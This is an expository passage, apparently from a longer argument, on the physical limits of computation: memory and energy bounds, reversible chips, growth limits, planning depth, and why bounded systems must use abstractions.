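The number of bits a system can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in. Physicists measure that number of states with entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of states and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A system can therefore store at most S/(k ln 2) bits, where S is its maximum entropy.

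Lloyd estimated this maximum for one kilogram of matter in one litre. The entropy is highest when all the matter has turned into radiation, at about 590 million kelvins, and the memory is then 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. Lloyd compares the contents of such a computer to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to control one.

A more modest design would store one bit in each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter, or about 10²⁵ bits per kilogram. Lloyd estimates that each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times per second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But at an input/output rate of 10¹² bits per second, reading a memory of just 10²³ bits once would take about 3,000 years.

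Two other limits apply whatever the computer is made of. Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, much more than Lloyd's estimate. The holographic bound depends only on the area of the surface around the system. Jordan gives it as about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre, which would allow about 5 × 10⁶⁷ bits in a one-litre sphere.

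Davies, in *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound*, gives a simple argument that an object's surface area limits its entropy. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area. If an object had more entropy than a black hole of the same size, one could add matter until it collapsed into that black hole. This would lower total entropy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Davies calls the limit a conjecture because there is no general proof. If it is right, doubling a computer's radius would only quadruple its maximum memory, although its volume would grow eightfold.

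### Erasing information

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit produces at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. The basic laws of physics never turn two different detailed states of an isolated system into the same state. Resetting a bit leaves it at 0 whether it started as 0 or 1, so the difference between those starting states must survive somewhere else. If no other part of the computer records it, it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. This doubles the number of states the surroundings could be in, which raises their entropy by k ln 2, equivalent to kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T.

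At room temperature, the Landauer minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, express this limit as 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far more than current hardware achieves. Thornton (2026) states in *RENESIS* that switching in ordinary chips uses about a million times the minimum energy.

John von Neumann had suggested earlier that every logical operation requires this much energy. That was wrong, because some operations erase nothing. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so one can recover the input from the output. AND does lose information, since an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. But a computer can replace AND with the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate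 again restores the original values.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can use reversible steps like these. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the final answer, and then runs the computation backwards to clear its working memory. This takes about twice as many steps and often far more memory, but in principle it needs no minimum energy per step.

In practice, a reversible computer still needs energy to learn from new data. Takahashi and Hayashi consider a computer that copies new data into a blank register by flipping a register bit wherever the data has a 1. The copying is reversible and can produce arbitrarily little heat, but the register is no longer blank. A system that keeps learning with a fixed amount of memory must eventually clear space, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. It can avoid this only if it receives blank memory from outside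 and the energy used to prepare that memory is left out of the total.

Correcting errors also takes energy, because the computer has to get rid of the information about what went wrong. Lloyd calculates that the one-kilogram computer would overheat unless fewer than one in 10¹⁰ operations went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the total output of the Sun. Heat would force any real machine to run much more slowly than its energy allows.

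### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Reversible chips exist, but only as early prototypes. Most use adiabatic logic, in which the supply voltage rises and falls gradually so that the circuit can return its charge to the supply. An ordinary circuit with capacitance C and voltage V loses ½CV² of energy each time it switches, no matter how slowly it runs. An adiabatic circuit loses about (RC/τ)CV², where R is its resistance and τ is how long the voltage takes to rise. Doubling τ halves this loss, but beyond some point leakage current wastes more energy than slower switching saves.

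Thornton notes that an adiabatic gate uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2 when it erases a bit, because it can't recover the charge and loses all the energy the charge carried. Avoiding erasure is therefore worthwhile long before chips approach that minimum. But adiabatic circuits trade speed for energy almost one for one, engineers still design most of them by hand, and Thornton thinks they are unlikely to become general-purpose processors. They are better suited to highly repetitive calculations.

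The British startup Vaire is trying to commercialize the technology. In May 2025 it told Kahn (2025) that early tests of its components suggested it could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes the company's Ice River test chip, which recycles energy with a power supply on the chip itself. TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* puts the saving at about 30 percent. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple, using shift registers and adders. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans to have a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and that theoretical estimates of the improvement in efficiency run up to 4,000-fold, which is far more than the 30 percent saving reported for Ice River.

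Superconducting memory has come much closer to the Landauer limit. In *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, Amir (2026) reports on a memory bit that flips using about five times the minimum energy, at −269°C. The minimum is about 72 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator would use about 71 joules to move one joule of heat from the chip to the room, which cancels the advantage exactly, and real refrigerators use several times more. A computer in deep space could do better because it could radiate its heat into surroundings at about 3 kelvins.

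### Why growth is at best polynomial

A computer can always become more powerful by getting bigger, but the speed of light limits how fast it can grow. If it expands in every direction at nearly that speed, its radius after t years is nearly t light-years, so its volume grows as t³. If each cubic metre performs the same number of operations per second, the computer's total operations per second also grow as t³, and the number of operations it has performed since the start grows as t⁴.

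Between its 100th and 1,000th years, such a computer would multiply its total by 10,000. Something that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10²⁷¹ over the same period. Any steady exponential growth eventually overtakes t⁴, however slow it is at first.

The real growth would be slower than t⁴. If each operation produces some heat, the heat has to leave through the surface, which grows only as t². The rate of computing then also grows as t², and the total amount of computing as t³.

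Gravity imposes an even tighter limit. A sphere as dense as water that expanded at nearly the speed of light would be massive enough to collapse into a black hole after about 22 minutes. The mass a sphere can hold without collapsing is proportional to its radius, not its volume, so the computer has to become less dense as it grows. Its energy then grows only as t, and the total number of operations as t².

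In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd found the same t² growth for the universe as a whole. The matter we could have received light from so far has an energy of roughly ρc² × c³t³, where ρ is its density and t is the age of the universe. Dividing by ħ gives the number of operations per second, and multiplying by t gives a total of about ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. With a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10 billion years, the total is about 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd ignored factors of ten or so throughout.

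The formula contains t⁴, but the number of operations grows only as t² because the density falls as the universe expands. The density is close to the critical density, at which expansion and gravity balance. That density is about 1/Gt², where G is the gravitational constant, and substituting it into the formula gives (t/t_P)² operations, where t_P is the Planck time. The universe could also store about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and radiation, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. The second figure is less certain because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

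Exponential growth reaches even these numbers quickly. A table with one bit for each setting of 299 light switches would fill all 10⁹⁰ bits. Checking every setting of 399 switches, at one operation each, would use up all 10¹²⁰ operations.

### The cosmic horizon

Even polynomial growth may have to stop. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy. If the acceleration continues, sufficiently distant regions will recede so fast that no signal from them can ever reach us, and no computer here could use the matter in them. Those regions lie beyond a boundary called the cosmic event horizon. Davies explains that if the density of dark energy stays constant, the horizon will settle at a radius not much larger than its present one.

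Applying the holographic bound to this horizon gives a maximum of about 10¹²² bits. As a rough check, a sphere with a radius of 17 billion light-years has a surface area of about 3 × 10⁵³ square metres, and each square metre allows about 10⁶⁹ bits. Davies attributes the 10¹²² figure to Lloyd, whose own paper gives 10¹²⁰, but a factor of 100 is within the accuracy of such estimates.

The cap of 10¹²² bits may not hold if dark energy weakens. Observations from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in 2024 and 2025 gave some evidence that it may be weakening, but not enough to meet physicists' standard for a discovery. Even if it is weakening, the light-speed limit on growth would still apply.

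In 1979, Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a civilization to perform infinitely many operations with a finite supply of energy. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the civilization could hibernate for longer and longer periods while the universe cooled, and use half of its remaining energy each time it woke up. A constant density of dark energy prevents this, because the cosmological horizon gives off faint radiation that keeps the temperature from falling below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. Turning all the matter inside the horizon into energy and using it at that temperature would allow about 10¹²² erasures.

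### How fast computing is growing now

Computing and algorithms have recently improved much faster than any of these polynomials. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a sixth each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this kind of progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

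Better algorithms cannot keep cutting the computing needed for a single task sixfold a year for long, even though limits on energy and memory do not directly restrict them. At that rate, a task that takes 10²⁶ operations would take less than one operation after 34 years. The improvement must slow down well before then, if only because a program has to read its data. New tasks can still benefit from new algorithms.

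Chips are improving more slowly than they used to. In June 2026, IBM announced a chip that holds almost 100 billion transistors in an area the size of a fingernail. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that it has nearly twice the density of the company's 2021 chip and is up to 70 percent more energy efficient. Density therefore rose by about 15 percent a year, whereas Lloyd wrote that computing power had doubled every two years for half a century.

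Computers are still far from these physical limits. A powerful AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Even if each counts as 10⁵ elementary logical operations, the chip is about 10²⁰ times slower than Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter, and 5 × 10³⁰ times slower than the one-kilogram computer that uses all of its energy. Engineers may never close most of that gap, but physics gives no reason to expect progress to stop soon.

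Exponential growth would still close the gap quickly. Lloyd estimated in 2001, erring on the high side, that all the world's computers performed about 10²³ elementary operations per second. If that number doubled every year, it would reach the limit for an Earth's mass of ordinary matter in about 140 years. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people or machines could collect more matter.

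### Planning depth

Planning depth is the number of steps ahead that a given amount of computing can search exhaustively. A problem with branching factor b has bᵈ plans of d steps, so a computer that can perform C operations, and uses only one for each plan, can search until bᵈ = C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

d = log C / log b.

For chess, b is about 35. A million times more computing adds 6 to the base-10 logarithm of C, and dividing 6 by log 35, which is about 1.54, gives about 3.9. The computer can therefore look about four plies further ahead, or two moves by each player. Ordinary chips use about a million times the Landauer minimum energy, so chips that reached that minimum would search only about four plies deeper on the same electricity.

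The table gives the depth for several amounts of computing. The row for the Sun assumes that each plan requires one erasure at room temperature.

| Computing | Operations | Depth, b = 2 | Depth, b = 35 (chess) | Depth, b = 250 (Go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper figure for training most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 86 | 17 | 11 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter for one second | 10⁴⁰ | 133 | 26 | 17 |
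| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer for one second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 169 | 33 | 21 |
| The Sun's whole output for 10 billion years | 4 × 10⁶⁴ | 215 | 42 | 27 |
| The universe so far | 10¹²⁰ | 399 | 78 | 50 |

Even 10¹²⁰ operations would be too few to enumerate the roughly 10¹²³ chess games of typical length. Everyday planning is even harder to search exhaustively, since someone who chooses among ten options every minute already has 10¹²⁰ possible plans for the next two hours.

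Assuming one operation per plan is far too generous, but even if checking a plan took a trillion operations, the search depth in chess would fall by only about eight plies. For the same reason, the disputes over the physical limits make little difference to the argument. Bremermann's figure and Lloyd's differ by a factor of four, which changes the depth by less than half a ply. Even if Jordan's objection led to a computer a billion billion times faster than Lloyd's, it would search only 12 plies deeper.

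A much more serious limitation is that the formula applies only where there is no shortcut like the warehouse robot's, which was to keep track of positions instead of plans. Chess has such a shortcut. A table recording whether each of the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ chess positions is a win, a loss or a draw would need only two bits per position. At one bit per nucleus, the whole table would take about 10²⁰ kilograms of matter, roughly a tenth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Perfect chess is therefore within the limits of physics, though hardly practical.

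### Quantum search

Quantum computers can search faster than classical ones, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with planning depth. Lov Grover discovered in 1996 that a quantum computer can find one correct item among N in about √N steps, even if it can only test candidates. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method limited to testing candidates can do substantially better. Searching bᵈ plans therefore takes about bᵈᐟ² steps, so the same number of steps reaches at most twice the depth. With 35 options at each step, 10¹²⁰ operations would reach a depth of about 155 instead of 78, and a million times more computing would add about eight steps instead of four.

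A computer the size of the universe could not achieve even this doubling. Grover's method works best as one long sequence of operations, and dividing it among 100 machines makes it only 10 times faster. Under Gorelik's limit, a single processor running since the Big Bang could have performed only about 4 × 10⁶⁰ operations in sequence. The rest of the 10¹²⁰ operations would have to run in parallel, which reduces the maximum depth from about 155 steps to about 117.

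## Why a bounded system must lose detail

Step 4 of the argument is that any capable system has to use abstractions that lose some of the world's detail. A limit on memory is enough to prove most of this step in a few lines, however hard planning is. But the proof doesn't show which details the system loses, and people often conclude more from it than it proves.

### The counting proof

A memory of m bits can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If the world has more states than that, at least two of them must leave the system's memory in the same state, however the system records its observations. The system can't distinguish those two states using memory alone. It can observe the world again, but if its memory is full, the new observation has to replace an old one. Its memory is therefore an abstraction, meaning a many-to-one map of the world.

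If describing the world takes n bits and a system has only m bits of memory, an average of 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ world states share each memory state. When every world state is equally likely, the system's chance of reconstructing the right one is at most 1 in 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. A system only ten bits short will get the full description right less than once in a thousand attempts, although it may still get nearly all of the individual bits right.

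Limited time has a similar effect. If a program reads one bit per step and stops after a million steps, its answer can't depend on more than a million bits, however much data it has access to.

Compression can get around the proof only when the data have some regularity. If the world occupies only a few of its possible states, as British traffic lights do, a good code needs far fewer bits. But strings with such regularity are rare. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ descriptions of at most n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in 500,000 strings of n bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

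Much of the physical world has little regularity at the finest level. Entropy measures how many bits the best possible code needs on average. For a litre of air at room temperature, this is about 8 × 10²³ bits, or a little over 30 per molecule. Storing them at one bit per atomic nucleus would take about 80 grams of matter, roughly 70 times the mass of the air.

Merging states causes no errors if the resulting abstraction is exact for the task, but a finite system can't always use an exact abstraction. This follows from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Fischer reviews. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many states as the thing it controls if each state of that thing calls for a different response. So a system with m bits must make mistakes at any task with more than 2ᵐ situations that all need different responses. Such tasks exist for every finite system, and predicting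 the whole world in detail is one of them. The law doesn't establish whether a superhuman system would often face such tasks.

### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

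This is a problem for the standard theory of learning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. Emmy can't store even one complete and correct hypothesis, so the truth is not on her list, and many of the usual mathematical guarantees fail. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, avoids the problem because it is in Alexei's position. It considers every computable environment at once, and no computer could run it.

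A short description can generate a very large world, so the fact that Emmy is smaller than the world doesn't quite prove that she must lose detail. If the universe began in a simple state and follows simple deterministic laws, a complete and correct hypothesis might fit on a sheet of paper. Emmy could have that sheet and still not know what is in the next room. To work that out from the sheet, she would have to simulate the history of the universe and then locate herself in the result. So she can't store the world's current state, though she might well be able to store its laws.

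Being part of the world also limits what an agent can gain by growing. To record everything outside itself, assuming there are no regularities to exploit, an agent needs at least as many possible states as everything outside it has. It would have to contain about half of the world's total information capacity, and would still have no room for a record of itself.

Wolpert proved a different kind of limit in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*. No physical computer can correctly predict the future of every other physical system before it happens. The theorem holds even if the computer is infinitely fast, and even if its input already contains the right answer. It assumes only that the universe could contain a second, equally powerful computer.

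The proof is a version of the liar paradox. Suppose somebody asks computer A whether computer B will answer yes, and asks B whether A will answer no. If A answers yes, then B's correct answer is no, which makes A wrong. If A answers no, then B's correct answer is yes, and A is wrong again, so the two computers can't both be infallible.

Wolpert shows that similar limits apply to observing the world, controlling it and remembering its past. But the theorem gives step 4 little support. The question A cannot answer correctly has a one-word answer, so the difficulty doesn't depend on how much detail A can hold. The theorem is also consistent with a computer that only ever gave one wrong answer.

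### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that the world is much bigger than any agent learning about it. If they are right, an agent may never have the capacity for the best fixed solution to its problem, and should keep revising an approximate one. A robot with enough memory to map one room, working in a building with a thousand, will do better by redrawing its map whenever it enters a room than by settling on one average map for the whole building.

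The opposing view is that small memory is a temporary problem. In conventional reinforcement learning, the environment has a fixed size, and the agent can grow until it can learn the best solution once and for all. This is plausible for ordinary chess, since a table of perfect play would fit in a small fraction of a dwarf planet. Scaling up has also been a major source of progress in AI, and researchers studying big worlds have often had to limit their agents artificially, for instance by capping their memory.

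In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) set out to show that an agent faces this constraint even when no handicap is imposed on it. They treat the environment as an infinite computer and the agent as a program running in a finite part of it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These simple rules are enough for patterns in the grid to carry out any computation. An agent in such a world is a finite block of cells that reads from some nearby cells, writes to others and updates its own.

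They prove that, for the agent, this amounts to acting in an infinitely large environment that it can only partly observe. The agent's cells limit its capacity, so it can't produce some behaviours. A block of ten cells, for example, has 1,024 internal states, and if its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. The argument is the same as in the counting proof, except that the limit now follows from the agent being part of the world. Making the agent bigger raises the limit but never removes it, because the grid is infinite.

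Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces x:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour).

An agent scores about zero if it repeats one action, because its behaviour is simple whether or not its past is known, or if it follows coin flips, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. The highest achievable score provably lies between αC and C, give or take a constant, where C is the agent's capacity and α is a fraction below one. An agent seeking a high score also provably does worse if it stops learning.

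The proof about learning is weaker than it sounds. In the version for general agents, an agent "stops learning" only when its internal state freezes completely, so even a running clock would count as still learning. In the version for reinforcement learning, interactivity is the difference between the prediction errors of a frozen predictor and those of one that keeps updating, so it is zero by definition if the predictor stops updating. An agent with another goal, such as keeping a house warm, might lose nothing by settling on a fixed policy.

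The measure can also reward behaviour that few people would call adaptive. An agent that kept repeating the same random million-bit string would score about a million on the general definition, because no short program could produce the string from scratch, but one could copy it from the agent's past. Lewandowski and colleagues do call the link between interactivity and adaptability speculative.

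The experiments had no outside environment. A neural network produced a sequence of actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and its only input was its own previous action. A simple linear predictor generated forecasts of the actions. The network's goal was to find actions that the predictor could forecast accurately if it kept learning but not if it stayed frozen.

Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, kept this up, producing something like a wave whose pattern kept changing. Their scores improved slightly with width and a lot with depth. Networks with the nonlinear units common in modern AI collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. This may be partly because the training method made a four-layer network behave like one with 40 layers, which is hard to train. The experiments compare learning methods on an artificial task, so they don't show how much detail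 about a real environment an agent would have to give up.

### Ashby's science of simplification

People were already arguing in the 1960s that physical limits on computation make simplification necessary. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann (1962) compared his limit on data processing with the size of some familiar search problems. A picture of 100 by 100 black or white squares has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, but a computer the size of the Earth could have processed only about 10⁹³ bits since the planet formed. He concluded that faster computers alone would not overcome researchers' difficulties with pattern recognition and theorem proving.

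Bremermann responded by looking for a better way to search. He noted that evolution faces the same explosion, since even 10,000 genes with two variants each have about 10³⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A search that changes one variable at a time can easily get stuck. Suppose a pair of switches scores ½ when both are off, 0 when only one is on, and 1 when both are on. Starting with both off, turning on either switch lowers the score, so the search never reaches the best setting. Bremermann guessed that sexual reproduction helps evolution escape such traps, and he tried to imitate it on a computer by combining solutions at which searches had got stuck. This worked on some problems with up to four variables but stalled with eight.

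Ashby drew a different lesson in remarks published in 1964. He extended Bremermann's calculation to the whole universe and wrote, as Fischer quotes him, that "Everything material stops at 10¹⁰⁰". A theorist facing larger problems therefore had to either attack the limit or accept it wholeheartedly, and Ashby accepted it. In a passage quoted in Improvisation Blog's *Ashby on Reconstructability* (2021), he predicted that systems theory would become a science of simplification.

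Ashby thought this limit was less likely to be overturned than the conservation of energy. He argued that energy conservation rests on observation, while the limit on a person with 10¹⁰⁰ units of resources follows from the basic idea of cause and effect. He was right that no discovery could let a system carry out a process that needs more steps than it has. But the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ comes from physics and could change, and whether a given problem needs that many steps depends on the problem.

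Bremermann's limit concerns bits, but some later writers compared it with numbers of states. Fischer discusses the cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville's argument that no teacher could strictly control a class of 30 pupils, because if each pupil's brain can be in a billion states, the class has 10²⁷⁰ possible states. Recording which state each pupil is in would take 30 bits per pupil, or 900 in all. Fischer rejects the claim that such modest systems exceed the Earth's computing capacity, and observes that human thinking seems to depend on ignoring vast ranges of options with hardly any effort.

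Ashby's private notes distinguish selecting one item from studying relations among many variables. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Bremermann's limit* summarizes a 1965 journal entry in which he set the limit on selecting one item at roughly 10 to the power 10⁴⁷ alternatives, far more than any classroom would present. In a 1966 entry, he located the difficulty more plausibly in relations that tie many variables together at once, as in his later example of 1,000 variables. He wrote that nobody can study an arbitrary relation of this kind among more than 270 variables.

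For an example of such a relation, suppose there are three switches and an even number of them are always on. Any two switches look unrelated, but together they determine the third, so someone who studied the switches only in pairs would never find the rule. In an aphorism that the Cybernetics Society has published, Ashby wrote that "Man adapts by conquering the reducible, the irreducible is impregnable".

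This is a better argument than the one about 10¹⁰⁰ states, but it depends on how many irreducible relations the world contains. Most known physical laws connect only a few quantities at a time. If a large system can be divided exactly into small pieces, a theorist can study the pieces without losing anything. Simplification in Ashby's sense is necessary only for whatever can't be divided this way.

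### Davies's protein calculation

Forty years after Ashby's remarks, the physicist Paul Davies used a similar inference to argue that life has laws of its own. His paper *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe* starts from Rolf Landauer and John Wheeler's view that a law of physics has no meaning beyond what the actual universe could calculate with it. The universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Davies argues that if predicting a system from its particles would take more than that, the laws governing the particles don't fully fix its behaviour, leaving room for further laws at a higher level.

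His test case is proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of n has 20ⁿ possible sequences. If each amino acid can point in about five directions, each sequence has 5ⁿ possible shapes. Genes are strings of four kinds of DNA unit, so a gene of n units has 4ⁿ possible sequences.

| What Davies counts | Possibilities | More than 10¹²⁰ when |
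|---|---|---|
| Protein sequences and their shapes | 20ⁿ × 5ⁿ = 10²ⁿ | n > 60 |
| Protein sequences alone | 20ⁿ ≈ 10¹·³ⁿ | n > 92 |
| Gene sequences | 4ⁿ ≈ 10⁰·⁶ⁿ | n > 200 |

Real proteins have between about 60 and 1,000 amino acids, and most genes are somewhat longer than 200 units. Davies finds it striking that a limit from cosmology is so close to the size of the molecules life depends on, and takes this as evidence that proteins work partly through principles that physics can't supply.

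AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence, often to within about the width of an atom. A chain of 200 amino acids has about 10¹⁴⁰ possible shapes on Davies's assumptions, more than the universe could have checked. AlphaFold typically takes minutes on a graphics processor because it doesn't check them. It learned from many thousands of shapes that biologists had already measured, and it compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

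This weakens the case for the factor 5ⁿ, and so for the threshold of 60, which depends on it. As with RSA-896, the number of possibilities is a poor measure of the work required. Davies partly anticipated this, noting that real proteins fold much too fast to be trying every shape and that a calculation could take shortcuts too. So he also gave a threshold of 92, which doesn't count the possible shapes.

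AlphaFold starts from a known sequence, so it doesn't reduce the number of possible sequences of n amino acids, which is 20ⁿ. But that number is irrelevant to Davies's claim that nobody could deduce what a protein does by applying physics to its chain of amino acids, because each protein has one sequence. The others matter to somebody who wants to survey every possible protein, and failing to complete that survey would not show that the laws of physics don't govern any particular protein.

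AlphaFold's success doesn't settle whether proteins have laws of their own. As a defender of Davies could point out, AlphaFold relies on patterns among whole proteins rather than deductions from physics, which is roughly what one would expect if such laws existed. The Margolus–Levitin limit gives a more direct objection to Davies. A protein of 100 amino acids has a mass of about 2 × 10⁻²³ kilograms. Even if all its mass counted as energy, it could pass through only about 10²⁵ distinguishable states in a thousandth of a second, which is long enough for many small proteins to fold. Following one protein through one folding therefore takes far fewer than 10¹²⁰ steps, at least for a quantum computer that can imitate the process directly.

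In *Biocosmology*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument without the protein calculation. They argue that nobody could derive today's living world from particle physics, even in principle, because evolution keeps enlarging the set of possible biological states in unpredictable ways. They say their results are far from firmly established. If they are right, a superhuman system would need biological concepts of some kind, but not necessarily the ones in human textbooks.

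### Losing detail without becoming coarse

The counting proof shows that a bounded system must merge states of the world. It can merge them in many ways. One is to lose fine detail but keep the large shapes, as a blurred photograph does.

Suppose a system with 1,000 bits of memory receives a picture of a million black or white dots. It could divide the picture into 1,000 blocks and record whether each is mostly black or mostly white. It could record 1,000 neighbouring dots exactly and ignore the rest. Or it could pick 1,000 random groups of dots from across the picture and record whether each group has an odd or even number of black dots.

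All three methods use the same amount of memory, and each merges an enormous number of pictures. The blocks would work best for telling a face from a landscape, and the exact patch would be better for reading a line of small print. The odd-or-even records look like noise to a person, and two pictures that differ by a single dot may have quite different records. But these records are excellent for checking whether anybody has altered the picture, because the chance that a given change leaves all 1,000 of them the same is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Computers use similar checks to detect errors in files.

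Scientists often measure a few variables very precisely and ignore the rest. Ashby pointed out, in a passage on the Improvisation Blog, that a real pendulum has a temperature, a crystalline structure, a film of moisture and some bacteria as well as a length and a position. Whoever studies it picks only a few of these variables. The LIGO gravitational-wave detectors measure changes in length of about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton, and discard nearly everything else about their surroundings.

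An agent can also move its fine detail around. The robot that redraws its map in every room has a precise map of one room and almost nothing about the other 999, but never a coarse map of the building. Human eyes work partly this way, with sharp vision only near the centre of the gaze. A system with better instruments could do the same at much smaller scales.

An agent that is part of the world it observes loses some detail. As Lewandowski and colleagues note, an agent made of many cells generally can't observe or act at the scale of single cells, or keep up with every time step of the world. But this rules out only the finest scales. A machine built from atoms may be unable to track every atom around it but still work with structures a few atoms across, about a billion times smaller than a person.

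## How abstraction makes planning affordable

Every bounded system has to lose some detail, but losing the right detail can greatly reduce the computation planning requires. Suppose a traveller is planning a journey of 30 steps, with 10 options at each step. There are 10³⁰ possible plans, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all. But suppose the traveller knows which landmark the route must reach after every fifth step. Each five-step stretch has only 10⁵ possible plans. If how the traveller completes one stretch doesn't affect the others, planning all six takes 6 × 10⁵ checks.

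If the traveller doesn't know the landmarks, the planner must also choose them. With ten candidates for the end of each stretch, there are 10⁶ combinations to compare on a rough map. Planning then takes about 1.6 million checks in total, which the same computer finishes in under two milliseconds. The number of plans for the whole journey is the product of the numbers for its stretches, but a planner that handles the stretches separately only has to check the sum of those numbers.

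Choosing the landmarks still takes exponentially more work as their number grows, so a much longer journey needs a rough map of the rough map, and so on. Richard Korf showed in 1987 that with enough levels, the total search can grow only in proportion to the length of the plan. Suppose a one-step plan at the top level becomes two steps at the next level, then four, and so on up to 32. Each step above the bottom level is a gap to fill with more detailed steps, so the planner fills 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 gaps. If each gap needs two steps with 10 options each, that is 100 checks per gap and 3,100 in total, compared with 10³² for a direct search. In general, if each step becomes k steps at the next level and there are b options per step, a plan of L steps takes about bᵏ(L − 1)/(k − 1) checks.

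Several planners can also work on different gaps at once. Montgomery and Durfee (1993) showed in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* that planning time can then grow as slowly as the logarithm of the plan's length. With enough planners, the 32-step plan takes five rounds, one per level, though the total work is the same.

### When the abstract plan can't be filled in

These savings depend on the abstract plan being a good guide to the detailed one. A rough map might show a bridge between two landmarks but not that the bridge is closed. The traveller would then have to backtrack and choose different landmarks, perhaps after planning several stretches in detail. This never happens if the hierarchy has the downward refinement property, which means that whenever the problem has a solution, every abstract plan can become a detailed one. Bacchus and Yang write in *Downward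 Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that few hierarchies have this property in practice.

In the example, backtracking alone is feasible. Even trying all million combinations of landmarks in full detail would take 6 × 10¹¹ checks, or about ten minutes. Many combinations share stretches, so a planner that stores its earlier results has only 510 different stretches to work out, which takes about 5 × 10⁷ checks.

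Interaction between the stretches is much worse. If the fuel the traveller uses on one stretch limits what is possible on the next, the planner has to search the two together, which takes 10¹⁰ checks. Three interacting stretches take 10¹⁵, and if all six interact, the planner needs the original 10³⁰. Bacchus and Yang identify this interaction as one of two ways hierarchical planning can fail. The other is that reaching one of the landmarks can be as hard as solving the original problem.

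With many levels, backtracking can also take a lot of computation, because a mistake near the top may not show up until much further down. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* models this by giving each abstract plan a fixed probability of being workable at the next level. Little time is wasted when the probability is high, since almost any choice succeeds, or when it is very low, since bad choices fail immediately. At intermediate probabilities, abstraction may bring no benefit, because bad plans get through several levels before they fail. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at intermediate ratios of clauses to variables for a similar reason. In experiments with two planning programs, ABSTRIPS and AbTweak, Bacchus and Yang found that a poor hierarchy sometimes made planning slower than having no hierarchy at all.

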